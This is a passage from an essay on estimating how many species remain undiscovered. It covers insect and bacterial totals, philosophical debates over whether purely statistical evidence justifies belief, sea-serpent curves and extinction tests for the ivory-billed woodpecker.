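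High ratios of insect species to tree species elsewhere don't settle the matter either, because the ratio for a whole can be lower than the ratio in every part. The reserve has an estimated 277 or so insect species per tree species, compared with 402 in Canada and 271 in California. Colwell and colleagues take this as a sign that their world total is, if anything, too low. But suppose two forests each have 100 tree species and 10,000 insect species, or 100 insect species per tree species. If the forests share all their insect species and none of their tree species, together they have 10,000 insect species and 200 tree species, a ratio of only 50. Similarly, according to Faurby and colleagues, there are more fungal species per plant species at single sites than in whole countries.

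The argument depends heavily on the tree ratio, as a rough check shows. Collectors have already found more than 93,000 barcode clusters in the reserve, nearly all of them presumably insects. Multiplying these by the tree ratio gives a world total of 5.7 million species, or 4.5 million if the reserve has 1,500 tree species instead of 1,200. The older consensus for all insects is about 6 million. If both that consensus and the tree ratio are right, collectors have already found between 76 and 95 per cent of the reserve's insects, which is hard to reconcile with so many singletons among the wasps. Rejecting the tree ratio makes 6 million easier to defend. With 333,000 species in the reserve, a world total of 6 million would need a ratio of 18 instead of 61.

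An estimate for French Guiana casts some doubt on the 333,000 as well. *Insects of French Guiana* compares 68 groups with the same groups in France and North America, and estimates that the territory probably has 100,000 to 120,000 insect species, with extremes of 67,000 and 184,000. French Guiana is about 50 times the size of the Costa Rican reserve. But the reserve has a greater range of climates, and the French Guiana estimate relies on old counts. It uses a figure of 95,000 insect species for North America, which the study describes as too low, and Colwell and colleagues cite a barcode-based estimate of 94,000 for Canada alone. The two methods give such different answers partly because one starts from insects that taxonomists have named and the other from DNA.

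### Whether the result is still a lower bound

Colwell and colleagues call their world total a lower-bound estimate. A statistical argument supports that description for the figure of 2,394 wasps. For the later figures, it depends on two assumptions that no theorem guarantees: that the traps caught no larger a share of all insects than of microgastrines, and that insects are at least as varied around the world as the trees or other animals used for scaling.

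Dividing one minimum by another doesn't necessarily give a minimum. If one box holds at least 10 balls and another at least 2, the first doesn't necessarily hold at least five times as many, since the second might hold 100. To keep the world total low, a researcher should divide by the highest reasonable number of trees in the reserve. The botanist Nelson Zamora put that number between 1,200 and 1,500. Colwell and colleagues say they chose their figure of 20.3 million conservatively, but they divided by 1,200. Dividing by 1,500 gives a lower total of 16.3 million.

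The six reported totals based on trees range from 13.3 million to 24.7 million. The lowest is based on dividing 60,065, the number of tree species botanists had named, by 1,500. If we also use the bottom of the confidence interval for the wasps, the total falls to 12.4 million. This is still twice the old consensus, so the choice of 1,200 doesn't account for the main result. But 12.4 million is not a true lower bound, because we get it by assuming that the number of insect species scales up in the same proportion as the number of tree species.

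The confidence interval around the figure of 20.3 million, from 18.7 million to 22.3 million, reflects only the uncertainty about the wasps. It is narrower than the spread produced by different counts of trees, and it does not account for the chance that trees are the wrong basis for scaling up.

Some press reports added to the confusion. Scientific American paired the 333,000 insects with the point estimate for wasps, 3,405, but using that estimate in step 4 gives about 473,000 insects in the reserve, and step 5 then gives 28.9 million in the world. UConn Today's *There May Be Three Times as Many Insect Species as Previously Thought* and Smithsonian magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species* pair the 333,000 with the right number of wasps, about 2,400. GDFCF's *Decades of Discovery in Área de Conservación Guanacaste Reshape Our Understanding* (2026), from a conservation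 fund that supports the reserve, gives a range of "14–30 million". This range isn't a confidence interval, because its bottom comes from the lower bound for wasps and its top from the point estimate. Scaling up the interval for the point estimate in the same way would give about 21 million to 43 million.

### A simulated Earth

Researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere reached a far lower figure, between 1 million and 3 million species of land animal, without counting any insects. Imperial College London's *New simulation of life on Earth reveals hidden diversity of undiscovered species* describes how they combined two models. One simulates how many individual animals of each size and diet live in each part of the world. The other, neutral theory, relates the number of species to the number of individuals and the rate at which new species arise.

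Taxonomists have already named about a million insects, so the bottom of this range leaves almost nothing to discover. The top is less than a quarter of the lowest total that Colwell and colleagues report for insects alone. The simulation avoids the problem of choosing a typical tree or reserve, but it depends on how fast new species arise. For most animals, no one can observe this often enough to measure the rate, and the researchers had to estimate it along with the number of species. If beetles split into new species faster than the model allows, the total will be too low.

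According to the release, the result agrees with previous estimates. It overlaps with the range of 2 to 7 million from the reanalysis of Erwin's method, but it is well below the estimate of about 5.6 million land animal species that follows from Mora and colleagues' work, even though Derek Tittensor took part in both studies.

### Millions or trillions of bacteria

Estimates of the number of species differ far more for bacteria than for insects. Wiens cites two projections that used DNA, one of 3.2 trillion species by Locey and Lennon (2016) and one of 2 to 4 million by Louca and colleagues (2019). The first is about a million times the second.

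Locey and Lennon relied on scaling laws, which describe how the number of species rises with the number of individuals. A small error in the exponent of such a law becomes a large error in the estimate when researchers extend the law far beyond their data. Suppose the number of species grows in proportion to N^z, where N is the number of individuals, and a researcher extends the law from 10^10 microbes to 10^30. The number of species then grows by a factor of 10^(20z), which is 10 million if z = 0.35 and 100 million if z = 0.40. A difference of 0.05 in the exponent, which might be hard to detect in the data, changes the answer tenfold. This extrapolation would cover more than 60 doublings, whereas Corbet's forecasts became unreliable once he more than doubled his collecting effort.

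The low estimate has a different weakness. In *Vast (but avoidable) underestimation of global biodiversity*, Wiens objects to how Louca and colleagues estimated the number of bacterial species that live in animals. Louca and colleagues estimated that the ant genus *Cephalotes*, which has 130 species, hosts only 40 species of bacteria, then assumed that every other animal genus hosts about as few. Yet a survey of 29 species from *Cephalotes* and three related genera found 1,019 bacterial species, and another survey found 9,301 in 218 insect species.

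These surveys suggest that 40 is too low, but they don't show how many bacterial species live in one insect species and nowhere else, which is the number needed for a world total. A bacterium common in soil might turn up in hundreds of insect species. Wiens estimates the number of bacterial species unique to each insect species and multiplies it by the number of insect species. This gives hundreds of millions of bacterial species or more, but any error in the insect total changes the result by the same proportion. Replacing 6 million insect species with 20 million more than triples the estimate without any new data on bacteria.

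### When agreement between methods counts as evidence

For decades most estimates of the number of insect species were near 6 million, and researchers often took this agreement as a sign that the figure was right. In a 2015 paper, *New approaches narrow global species estimates for beetles, insects, and terrestrial arthropods*, Nigel Stork and colleagues presented four estimates of the number of beetle species, which ranged from 0.9 million to 2.1 million and averaged 1.5 million. They called the estimates independent and argued that their surprisingly narrow range was a reason to trust them.

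Agreement between methods is good evidence when they would probably have disagreed if they were wrong. Four people who describe an accident after reading the same newspaper report don't confirm one another's accounts. Similarly, if several methods all start from common, well-studied species, their estimates may all be too high by a similar factor and still agree closely. Faurby and colleagues think this has happened. They add that the problem can affect even a method without this bias, such as Mora and colleagues', if researchers trust it because its estimate matches the biased ones.

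Researchers also choose methods partly by their results, as Schellenberger Costa and colleagues did with their discovery curve. Researchers are more likely to look for a mistake when an answer is unusual, so published estimates can cluster around an old figure without confirming it.

Colwell and colleagues note that their 20.3 million is similar to an earlier estimate of 21 million, which was reached by an entirely different method. Li and Wiens (2022), in *Estimating global biodiversity*, got the earlier figure by multiplying the older consensus by 3.1 to allow for hidden, or cryptic, species. They took the multiplier from a review of genetic studies. After also allowing for mites, worms, microbes and other organisms that may live on only one kind of insect, they estimated that there are 563 million to 2.2 billion species of all life.

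Like Erwin's tree, the multiplier may not be representative. Scientists need DNA from several places to find hidden species, and they have it mostly for widespread insects. Among mammals, species that appear to contain hidden ones have much larger ranges than the rest. Undescribed insects probably have smaller ranges than described ones, so they may contain fewer hidden species. Wiens accepts that this could make the estimate too high.

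Even if both totals are right, the two studies don't support each other much, because they disagree about how many species look alike. Li and Wiens start with 6 or 7 million kinds of insect that a specialist could tell apart by eye, and count about three species within each. Colwell and colleagues count barcode clusters, which mostly matched single species in tests on well-known animals. If that holds for tropical insects, a specialist could tell most of their 20 million species apart by eye, and applying Li and Wiens's multiplier to them would give about 63 million. If barcodes had split most well-known species into three clusters, the two studies would have confirmed each other.

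Stork had helped to establish the lower figures, but he told Scientific American that the new study was "a game changer". His reaction suggests that the agreement among the earlier estimates had settled little. If he had regarded them as independent confirmations of about 6 million, a total three times as high would have looked more like a mistake.

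## Whether a high probability is enough for belief

Estimates of the number of insect species differ by many millions, but hardly anyone doubts that some remain undiscovered. Suppose this is overwhelmingly probable. Someone could respond with a high credence (a degree of confidence between 0, certainly false, and 1, certainly true) or with outright belief. A person with a credence of 0.999 that there is an undiscovered beetle species thinks it extremely likely, while a person who believes it outright holds that there is one and is mistaken if there isn't.

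Some philosophers think that purely statistical evidence, however strong, can justify only the high credence. Their main examples are lotteries and trials.

### A thousand tickets

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. But it seems premature to say that a ticket has lost before hearing the result.

Raising the probability further doesn't seem to be enough to justify belief. In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), the philosopher Martin Smith discusses Bob, who has one ticket in a local lottery with 100 tickets and another in a national lottery with a million. The local winning number read out on television isn't Bob's, and he hasn't heard the national result. He can reasonably say that he has lost the local lottery and throw that ticket away, but he should keep the national one. Yet the announcer could have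 made a mistake. If that happens more than once in 10,000 draws, the chance that Bob has won the local lottery is more than about 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. He would then be more likely to have won the local lottery than the national one.

Henry Kyburg described a further problem, the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose we may believe anything that is at least 99 per cent probable. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, we may then believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will. This happens because small risks add up. The chance that ten particular tickets all lose is 99 per cent, but for 500 tickets it is 50 per cent and for all 1,000 it is zero.

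Kyburg's solution was to deny that people who are justified in believing several things are always justified in believing what follows from them together. The drawback is that someone can then be justified in holding a set of beliefs while knowing that at least one of them is false. Smith instead denies that we are justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

The same paradox can arise with trapped insects. By the Good-Turing estimate, each new wasp from the Costa Rican reserve has a 98.1 per cent chance of belonging to a species already found. Someone who believes everything that is at least 98 per cent probable would believe this of each of the next 1,000 wasps. But if the estimate is exactly right and the wasps arrive independently, the chance that all 1,000 belong to known species is less than one in 100 million, so the same person would also believe that at least one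 will belong to a species not yet found.

### Gatecrashers and buses

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid and the rest had climbed over the fence. There were no tickets and no witnesses, so the chance that any given spectator had not paid is 50.1 per cent. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers should apparently be able to sue any spectator and win. They could then sue all 1,000 and win every case, including the 499 against people who had paid.

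People are uncomfortable relying on statistics alone even when the percentage is higher. In Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty*, 100 people attend a concert for which only one ticket was sold. Joe was there, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he is a gatecrasher. Most people would still be reluctant to tell his employer or have him punished. They would be much more willing if a witness said she had seen him climb the fence, even though such witnesses are probably wrong more than one time in 100.

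In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss describes two other standard cases. In one, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell afterwards which prisoner hid, so each has a 96 per cent chance of being a murderer. In the other, a blue bus hits a car at night. One company runs 80 per cent of the city's blue buses, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was.

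The bus example is based on a real case that Thomson (1986) discusses. The injured woman lost her case. She could show only that a negligently driven bus had harmed her on Main Street and that the defendant had the sole franchise for a bus line there. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed in experiments that people other than judges and philosophers are also reluctant to rely on such figures, and call this the Wells effect.

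### Evidence that depends on the fact

Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation is that the statistics lack the right causal connection to the fact. In her example, the size of Red Cab's fleet makes it 60 per cent likely that the taxi in an accident belonged to that company. If a witness saw a red taxi hit someone, the taxi caused her to say so, but the fleet would have been the same size whichever taxi was involved. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Thomson, evidence about the individual case is meant to give a kind of guarantee that a verdict isn't right merely by luck. They add that such evidence often raises the probability only a little, while statistics can raise it a lot.

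Thomson and the other philosophers who propose such tests don't apply them to undiscovered species, so the verdicts on beetles below go beyond what they wrote. The evidence for undiscovered beetles fails Thomson's test, read strictly, because the uncaught species played no part in causing it. A looser reading could allow the evidence and the fact it supports to share a common cause, as Goldman did. Whatever makes many beetle species rare might be such a cause. But this reading would also accept the taxi figures, because Red Cab's decision to buy so many taxis explains both its share of the fleet and the high chance that one of its taxis was involved. A causal test that excludes the taxi figures therefore seems to exclude the beetle evidence as well.

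Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, propose a different test, which is whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. They imagine a witness who is about 70 per cent reliable and says that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If it had belonged to someone else, she would probably have said something different, but a figure showing that the company runs 70 per cent of the city's buses would have been the same. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, argue that knowledge requires sensitivity and that beliefs based on statistics lack it. According to Krauss, they don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, but they worry about incentives, because a spectator who will lose in court whether or not they pay has less reason to pay.

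Would we still believe in undiscovered beetles if there were none? That depends on how there came to be none:

- If every uncaught beetle vanished from the forests tonight, the museum drawers and trap records would stay the same. We would go on believing, so the belief is insensitive.
- If there had always been few enough beetle species for collectors to find them all, surveys would have stopped turning up new ones. We would probably not believe, so the belief is sensitive.

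A common way to judge such cases is to keep the past as it actually was for as long as possible, which favours the first answer. But this rule also counts against some ordinary beliefs. The philosopher Ernest Sosa described a man who drops a rubbish bag down the chute of his apartment building and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. He would still have believed this if the bag had snagged on the way down, yet he seems to know where it is. A defender of sensitivity has replied that the man knows only that the bag is probably there, but most philosophers are unlikely to give up so much everyday knowledge.

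Smith adds that insensitive beliefs can be reasonable. If Bob had won the local lottery but someone had misread the winning number, Bob would still have believed that he had lost, and just as reasonably. Failing the test may therefore not make a belief in undiscovered beetles less reasonable than many everyday beliefs.

### Whether a mistake would need explaining

Smith proposes that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's falsehood would require special explanation. If a witness says she saw Joe climb the fence and he didn't, she lied or misperceived, or someone was disguised as Joe. If Joe happens to be the one person who bought a ticket, that needs no special explanation, because someone had to be that person.

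Smith calls this relation normic support. He ranks possible situations by how normal they are, where a less normal situation needs more explanation. Evidence E normically supports a claim P if, among the situations that fit E, the most normal one where P is true is more normal than the most normal one where P is false.

On this view, an event can be unlikely without being abnormal. A particular ticket winning the lottery is very unlikely but normal. An apparently healthy person suddenly dying of a heart attack is abnormal, because we would want to know what went wrong. We may therefore believe that a healthy friend is still alive but not that a particular lottery ticket has lost. The view also avoids the lottery paradox, because the odds alone don't justify believing that any particular ticket will lose.

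The proposal has severe consequences for statistics. Smith explores them in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* with the example of flipping 100 fair coins. The chance that they all land heads is about one in 10^30, but every other sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, one of the sequences has to happen, and none needs more explanation than the rest. Smith therefore leans towards what he calls the austere stance, on which we may believe that 100 heads almost certainly won't happen, but not simply that it won't happen.

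Smith contrasts this austere stance with a more moderate view, on which we may rule out extreme results and believe, for example, that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, which is more than 90 per cent likely. But suppose every possible sequence has its own lottery ticket. Smith's ticket has a sequence with 59 heads, and his friend Bruce's has one with 58. If Smith believed there would be no more than 58 heads, it would make sense for him to pay Bruce to swap, although the two tickets have the same chance of winning. Smith doesn't claim this settles the matter, and admits his sympathy for the austere stance may come from views he already held.

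If butterflies enter a net at random, the austere stance applies to Corbet too. It would have been an extraordinary fluke for him to catch every species in the area, 118 of them exactly once. But on Smith's view, a fluke produced by a random process needs no explanation. Corbet would be justified in believing that he had almost certainly missed some species, but not in believing that he had missed some. The same goes for the lower bound of 2,394 Costa Rican wasp species.

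One worry about Smith's view is that it also undermines ordinary measurement, since random disturbances affect every weighing scale. Smith replies that a scale's function is to show weight, so a large error means that something has interfered with it, even if the interference was random. This reply doesn't obviously help with insect traps, because their function is to catch insects, and a trap that happens to catch an unrepresentative set of species hasn't malfunctioned.

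The case for believing that an undiscovered beetle species exists is stronger than the case from Corbet's table, because it doesn't depend only on random draws. If there were no such species, every beetle in every unsearched treetop would belong to a species that someone had already collected. Yet different habitats usually have different species, and taxonomists keep describing new animals. It would be hard to understand how people had found every species in the world's treetops without searching most of them. If the belief turned out to be false, the mistake therefore seems to be the kind that would need explaining, though someone who thinks species are distributed largely by chance could disagree.

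Critics doubt that normalcy is the right idea. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and argues that normic support doesn't explain why courts are reluctant to rely on bare statistics. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that Smith's own examples favour an explanationist theory, which ties justification to how well a belief explains the evidence.

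### Mice and machines

Another account allows some purely statistical beliefs. Imagine a lottery machine that reads handwritten tickets, throws out the odd numbers and picks the winner at random from the rest. Very occasionally it misreads an odd number as even. According to this account, someone with an odd-numbered ticket is justified in believing it will lose, because the machine is designed to reject such tickets. The account doesn't justify the same belief about a ticket in an ordinary lottery, where nothing is designed to reject that particular ticket.

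A similar distinction applies to evidence about a phone theft. Suppose the only evidence against Jake is that men from his community are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and the other suspect is a woman from the same community. On this account, that is not enough to believe that Jake did it, but evidence that he has regularly stolen phones for years can be. When evidence supports a claim only by making it probable, belief requires reason to think that the thing in question has a "goal-directed disposition" to be that way. The machine has one because of its design. Jake, if he regularly steals phones, has one because he is disposed to choose to steal, and people who function properly do what they choose to do.

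Nobody can have reason to attribute a disposition to a thing without already having reason to think it exists, so on this account a high probability alone can never justify believing that something exists. The account's defender accepts this result for arguments that the laws of physics make God's existence probable.

But the restriction doesn't apply when a claim is the best explanation of the evidence. For example, we may infer van Fraassen's mouse from the missing cheese because we already know that mice exist, often get into houses and like cheese. Now suppose someone invents a rare substance that no known animal wants, hides it well and finds that it keeps disappearing. Even if an unknown creature is probably taking it, it is much less clear that we may believe in one.

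An undiscovered beetle is more like the mouse than the unknown creature, because we already know that beetles exist and that species can go unnoticed for centuries. But the missed species don't explain what collectors find in their traps. The rarity of many species explains the many singletons. If many species are rare, collectors have very probably missed some, but this second step relies on probability. So even if an inference to the best explanation justifies believing that many species are rare, we still have to ask whether a high probability is enough to believe that some were missed.

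### The case for trusting the odds

Krauss argues that courts should accept statistical evidence as sufficient, even for a criminal conviction. Krauss doesn't dispute that such evidence lacks the features philosophers have identified, but asks why a trial should need them. The main purpose of a trial is to find out what happened, and most philosophers who object to statistical evidence don't claim that it makes verdicts less accurate. Ignoring good evidence also harms victims and their families. Krauss thinks the people affected by trials would care mainly about how likely a mistake is. Civil courts already accept statistics in some cases where the harm is collective or nobody can tell who caused it. Krauss largely sets aside policy reasons, such as a defendant's right to be treated as an individual.

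A court could require less than knowledge, or more than a justified belief, so Krauss's argument doesn't settle what anyone should believe. *Justification as would-be knowledge* argues against Smith that a belief is justified if the evidence makes it likely enough, and that this view gives a plausible account of lottery beliefs. Ebert and colleagues (2018) describe earlier studies in which about 80 per cent of participants judged that someone could justifiably believe a claim about a lottery ticket on statistics alone. The intuition that such beliefs are unjustified is therefore weak support for a theory that rules them out, since most people don't seem to share it.

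The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives an example in which improbability alone seems to be enough even for knowledge. Sixty golfers enter a tournament on a course with one short but very difficult hole. Before it starts, you think that surely they won't all get a hole-in-one there. You seem to know this, not just that it is likely. If each golfer had a 50% chance and their shots were independent, the chance that all sixty would succeed would be about one in a billion billion, and the real chance is far smaller. Your belief isn't sensitive, since you would have held it even if all sixty were about to succeed.

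In another of Vogel's examples, someone has opened a bank vault with the correct combination. Only the president and the treasurer know it, and the president was in surgery at the time. The treasurer's lawyer suggests that the night watchman dialled the right numbers by luck. Vogel thinks we know that the watchman didn't, although he agrees that people don't know that their own lottery tickets will lose.

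Smith could reply that golf shots differ from coin flips, because everyone would suspect a trick if sixty golfers in a row got a hole-in-one. That reply would also help with the beetles. It would look just as suspicious if collectors had found every species without searching most of the places where beetles live.

### Some beetle and this beetle

"Not all sixty golfers will get a hole-in-one" means that at least one of them will miss. Like "there is an undiscovered beetle", it is a claim that something of a certain kind exists. The legal puzzles are about individuals. People readily accept that 501 people at the rodeo didn't pay, or that there are 24 murderers in the prison yard, but they hesitate to conclude from those figures that Joe didn't pay or that one particular prisoner is a murderer.

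Part of the reason may be moral, since a false accusation wrongs Joe, while saying there were gatecrashers accuses nobody in particular. But that can't explain the lottery, where no one is accused. A more general reason is that a claim that something exists can be true in many ways. Suppose blue buses cause twenty accidents without witnesses, and one company runs 80 per cent of the blue buses. A court might reasonably refuse to blame the company for any one accident. But if the accidents are independent, the chance that the company's buses caused none of them is about one in 95 trillion.

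Adding more cases therefore makes "all of these" less probable and "at least one of these" more probable. Evidence for undiscovered beetles accumulates in the same way across thousands of poorly searched forests, although neighbouring forests share many species and so aren't fully independent. The claim that the Costa Rican reserve has at least one undiscovered wasp species is also more likely to be true than the claim that it has at least 980.

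Putting a claim in this form doesn't always help. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a guaranteed winner, "ticket 1 will lose" means the same as "one of the other 999 tickets will win", so if we can't believe one, we can't believe the other. The claim about ticket 1 is a problem because there are 999 others exactly like it, and all 1,000 can't be true together. "There is an undiscovered beetle" doesn't naturally belong to a set like that, because no equally well-supported claims about moths or spiders would together contradict it.

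Rejecting every statistical claim of this form would be awkward, as the example of heart attacks shows. We may be justified in believing of each apparently healthy person that they won't have a fatal heart attack soon. If so, and if we may combine these beliefs, then we may believe that nobody in a crowd of a million such people will have one soon. Smith acknowledges this consequence and doesn't find it clearly disastrous, though it is one reason he stays neutral on whether justified beliefs can always be combined. But most people believe, because of statistics, that some people in the crowd will have a fatal heart attack soon.

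### What belief adds in practice

The lottery with coins shows that outright belief can affect what someone does, since a person who believed their ticket would lose would try to swap it. It is hard to find a similar decision about undiscovered beetles. Suppose an expedition would expect to find 75 new species if there are any to find. Lowering the organisers' credence that some exist from 1 to 0.999999 would lower the expected number of finds by less than 0.0001.

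Extreme bets could separate belief from high credence alone. Suppose someone offers you a penny, and in return you must pay £1 million if there are no undiscovered beetles. If your credence that there are some is 0.999999, you should refuse, because your expected payment is £1. Someone who took it for granted that such beetles exist would accept the penny. But Smith thinks it can be irrational to take even a justified belief for granted when the stakes are high, so a believer could refuse as well.

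Belief also affects what people say. Bob shouldn't announce that he has lost the national lottery, but biologists say flatly that undiscovered species exist, and listeners rarely object. On the austere stance, a biologist whose only evidence was a random sample should add "almost certainly". Adding it would be easy and would hardly change anyone's plans.

The choice between belief and credence matters much more for estimates of how many species there are. The calculation from Costa Rican traps to 20.3 million insect species has five steps. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of being about right, the chance that all five were would be only 59 per cent. A researcher who simply believed each step would treat the total as established, while one who kept track of credences would see a 41 per cent chance of at least one serious error.

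## Whether the argument extends to particular animals and to alien life

Collectors have good reasons to believe in undiscovered beetles, because they have already caught many previously unknown species, they know roughly how often new ones turn up, and they have traps that can catch beetles. People make similar arguments about sea monsters, species that may have died out and life on other planets, but at least one of these reasons is weak or missing in each case.

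### Large animals in the sea

In *A Cumulative Species Description Curve For Large Open Water Marine Animals* (1998), Charles Paxton, a fisheries ecologist and statistician, plotted a discovery curve for open-water animals more than 2 metres long, using species descriptions from 1830 to 1995. The curve was still rising, and he fitted a hyperbola to it to estimate that at most about 47 species remained undescribed. Biologists were describing a new species roughly every 5.3 years, and he expected the next ones to be whales or dolphins.

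The choice of a hyperbola matters because this curve approaches its limit very slowly. One that reaches half its final total after 50 years takes 450 years to reach 90 per cent and 950 years to reach 95 per cent. In 2005 the statisticians Andrew Solow and Woollcott Smith re-analysed the discovery record with a different method and estimated that only about 10 species remained undiscovered.

Paxton's own forecasts varied too. *Large sea animals of over two meters that remain to be discovered* (Salusbury, 2007), a report of a talk by Paxton, describes one version of the model that predicted minus one undiscovered species. Paxton blamed the assumption that people had searched equally hard since 1758. After allowing for changes in effort, he forecast 15 undiscovered species, give or take five, in addition to the 306 known ones. Separate curves for sharks, whales, bony fish and invertebrates gave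 a total of only nine undiscovered species.

The Society for Marine Mammalogy's *List of Marine Mammal Species and Subspecies* (2024) includes seven whale and dolphin species that biologists named after 1998. Paxton's rate of one new species every 5.3 years implied about five new large animals of all kinds by 2024, so it was too low even before counting fish. Five of the seven were named in 2005 or later, which is already half of Solow and Smith's total. Four were named after the 2007 talk in which Paxton forecast three more whales, give or take three.

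Some of these species were new only because biologists split an old one. Carroll, McGowen and colleagues (2021), in *Speciation in the deep*, compared the DNA and skulls of True's beaked whales from the North Atlantic and the Southern Hemisphere and concluded that they were two species. They named the southern one Ramari's beaked whale. Biologists had known about the southern animals, which grow to more than 5 metres, since 1959. No one can yet reliably tell the two species apart by outward appearance.

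### One reported sea serpent

Loren Coleman, who writes about legendary animals, welcomed a study of this kind under the headline *Sea Serpents Likely To Be Discovered* (2009). Michael Woodley, Darren Naish and Hugh Shanahan had fitted two curves to the dates on which biologists described pinnipeds, the group that includes seals, sea lions and walruses. One curve implied that as many as 15 species remained, the other close to none. The researchers also considered three legendary animals that some writers had interpreted as pinnipeds:

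- the long-necked sea serpent, supposedly a sea lion with a neck 2 to 3 metres long
- the merhorse, supposedly 4 to 30 metres long
- the tizheruk, a snake-headed animal of the Pacific Arctic

The team's press release said that three "so-called sea-serpents" were "extremely likely to be discovered". It also quoted Woodley urging scepticism, because all known pinnipeds are noisy and have close ties to land. He said that three new species matched the team's statistical expectations. But the curves gave 0 and 15, so almost any small number would have matched. Coleman thinks the long-necked serpent and the merhorse are the same species. That would leave two legendary animals instead of three, which would fit the curves just as well.

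The curves can't support any of these animals in particular, because they use only dates. They would be identical if every undiscovered pinniped looked like a common seal. To get from "some large sea animals remain undescribed" to "a long-necked sea serpent exists", we also need the chance that an undescribed animal is of that kind. Suppose there are 15 undescribed large animals and each has one chance in 1,000 of being a long-necked sea lion. The chance that such an animal exists is then at most 1.5 per cent, or at most 4.7 per cent with Paxton's original 47 species. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and a real one would have to come from anatomy and the fossil record. Recent discoveries suggest that it should be low, since the new whales and dolphins closely resemble species already known.

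An eyewitness report would add support only if people are more likely to make such reports when the animal exists. Paxton doubts this. In Live Science's *Get Kraken*, he says there are "without any doubt" unknown large animals in the sea, but that members of the public have probably not seen them. Such animals are presumably hard to detect, and he could think of only about ten people who would recognise a new marine mammal on sight.

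Paxton has also studied the mistakes witnesses make. He put a black, F-shaped model monster made of plastic pipes in Windermere, an English lake. According to Salusbury, people judged its size and shape fairly well but its distance very badly. Paxton also found that witnesses report sea monsters at much closer range than we would expect if animals surfaced at random around boats, which suggests that some sightings are much more likely to be reported than others.

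Fashion also seems to influence reports of sea monsters. Paxton and Naish analysed two centuries of reports and found that serpent-shaped monsters became less common, while a growing proportion of monsters had necks. The change followed nineteenth-century discoveries of fossil reptiles such as the long-necked *Plesiosaurus*, according to Discover Wildlife's *Sea serpent sightings influenced by marine fossils*. These discoveries could not have changed the shape of living animals, so at least some of the descriptions must owe more to the fossils than to anything in the water.

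Local reports have nevertheless led biologists to real animals. One example in Naish's *Cryptozoology at the Zoological Society of London* (Scientific American, 2011) is a Burmese monkey that biologists found in 2010 after hearing about a "monkey with an upturned nose". Whalers in Hokkaido, Japan, distinguished a small black beaked whale from the ordinary kind before *Description of a new species of beaked whale (Berardius)* (Yamada, Kitamura and colleagues, 2019) identified it as a new species. Whalers see many whales at close range, so they are better witnesses than a passenger who glimpses something from a ship. Even a weak report can be a reason to search, and in these cases biologists obtained specimens.

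### When a failed search counts against existence

No one has described a new species of seal or sea lion since 1953. Whether that counts against the long-necked sea serpent depends on how likely people were to have found it if it existed.

Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when someone has searched. If bears usually leave tracks in the snow, for example, finding no tracks around a cabin makes it less likely that a bear has visited. The philosopher Elliott Sober had examined the saying in 2009 using probabilities.

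Let d be the chance that a search would find the thing if it existed, and suppose the search never gives a false alarm. If the thing exists, the chance of finding nothing is 1 − d. If it doesn't exist, finding nothing is certain. By Bayes' theorem, a failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − d. Someone who starts with a credence of 50 per cent should end up with these:

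| Chance that the search would have succeeded | Credence after it fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Stephens adds that we must consider everything we know about the search. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, we learn nothing about bears from finding no tracks. Repeating a search also adds little if it misses the same things each time. A thousand more nights with a net near the ground would hardly affect the case for the existence of a butterfly that never leaves the treetops.

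Failed searches are strong evidence against a large unknown seal if it breeds on beaches, as known seals usually do. They are weaker evidence against an undiscovered beaked whale, because beaked whales spend little time at the surface and are hard to tell apart. Someone could defend the existence of the long-necked sea serpent by supposing that it never comes ashore. That would lower d, but it would also make the animal less like any known seal and so less probable to begin with.

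### Whether the ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct

Conservationists face the same problem when people stop seeing a species that certainly existed. In 1993 Solow published a simple test based on the dates of past sightings. Suppose there were n sightings during a period of length T, the last of them at time t. If the species survived throughout and people saw it at a constant average rate, each sighting was equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The chance that all n fell at or before t is

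p = (t/T)^n.

A very small p means that the long gap since the last sighting would be surprising if the species had survived.

The ivory-billed woodpecker, a large bird of the swamp forests of the American South, is a well-known case. Between 1897 and 1939 there were 22 years with physical evidence such as a specimen or an undisputed photograph. If we start the clock with the 1897 record, n = 21 and t = 42 years. By 2010, T was 113 years, so

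p = (42/113)^21, or about one in a billion.

The figure is too extreme, because the sighting rate wasn't constant. Thirteen of the 22 years fall before 1911, so probably the bird was becoming rarer, collectors were becoming less active, or both. If we count from 1917 instead, n = 6, t = 22 and T = 93, which gives p = (22/93)^6, or about one in 5,700. That is still strong evidence, but nearly 200,000 times weaker than the first result.

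Neither figure is the probability that the bird survived. Solow also gave a Bayesian version of the test, which assumes that extinction, if it happened, was equally likely at any time in the period. This version reduces a 50 per cent credence in survival to about 0.4 per cent when applied to the records from 1917 on. It still assumes a constant sighting rate while the bird was alive. If a few survivors had retreated to swamps that nobody visited, the chance of seeing them would have dropped, and the gap would be much weaker evidence of extinction.

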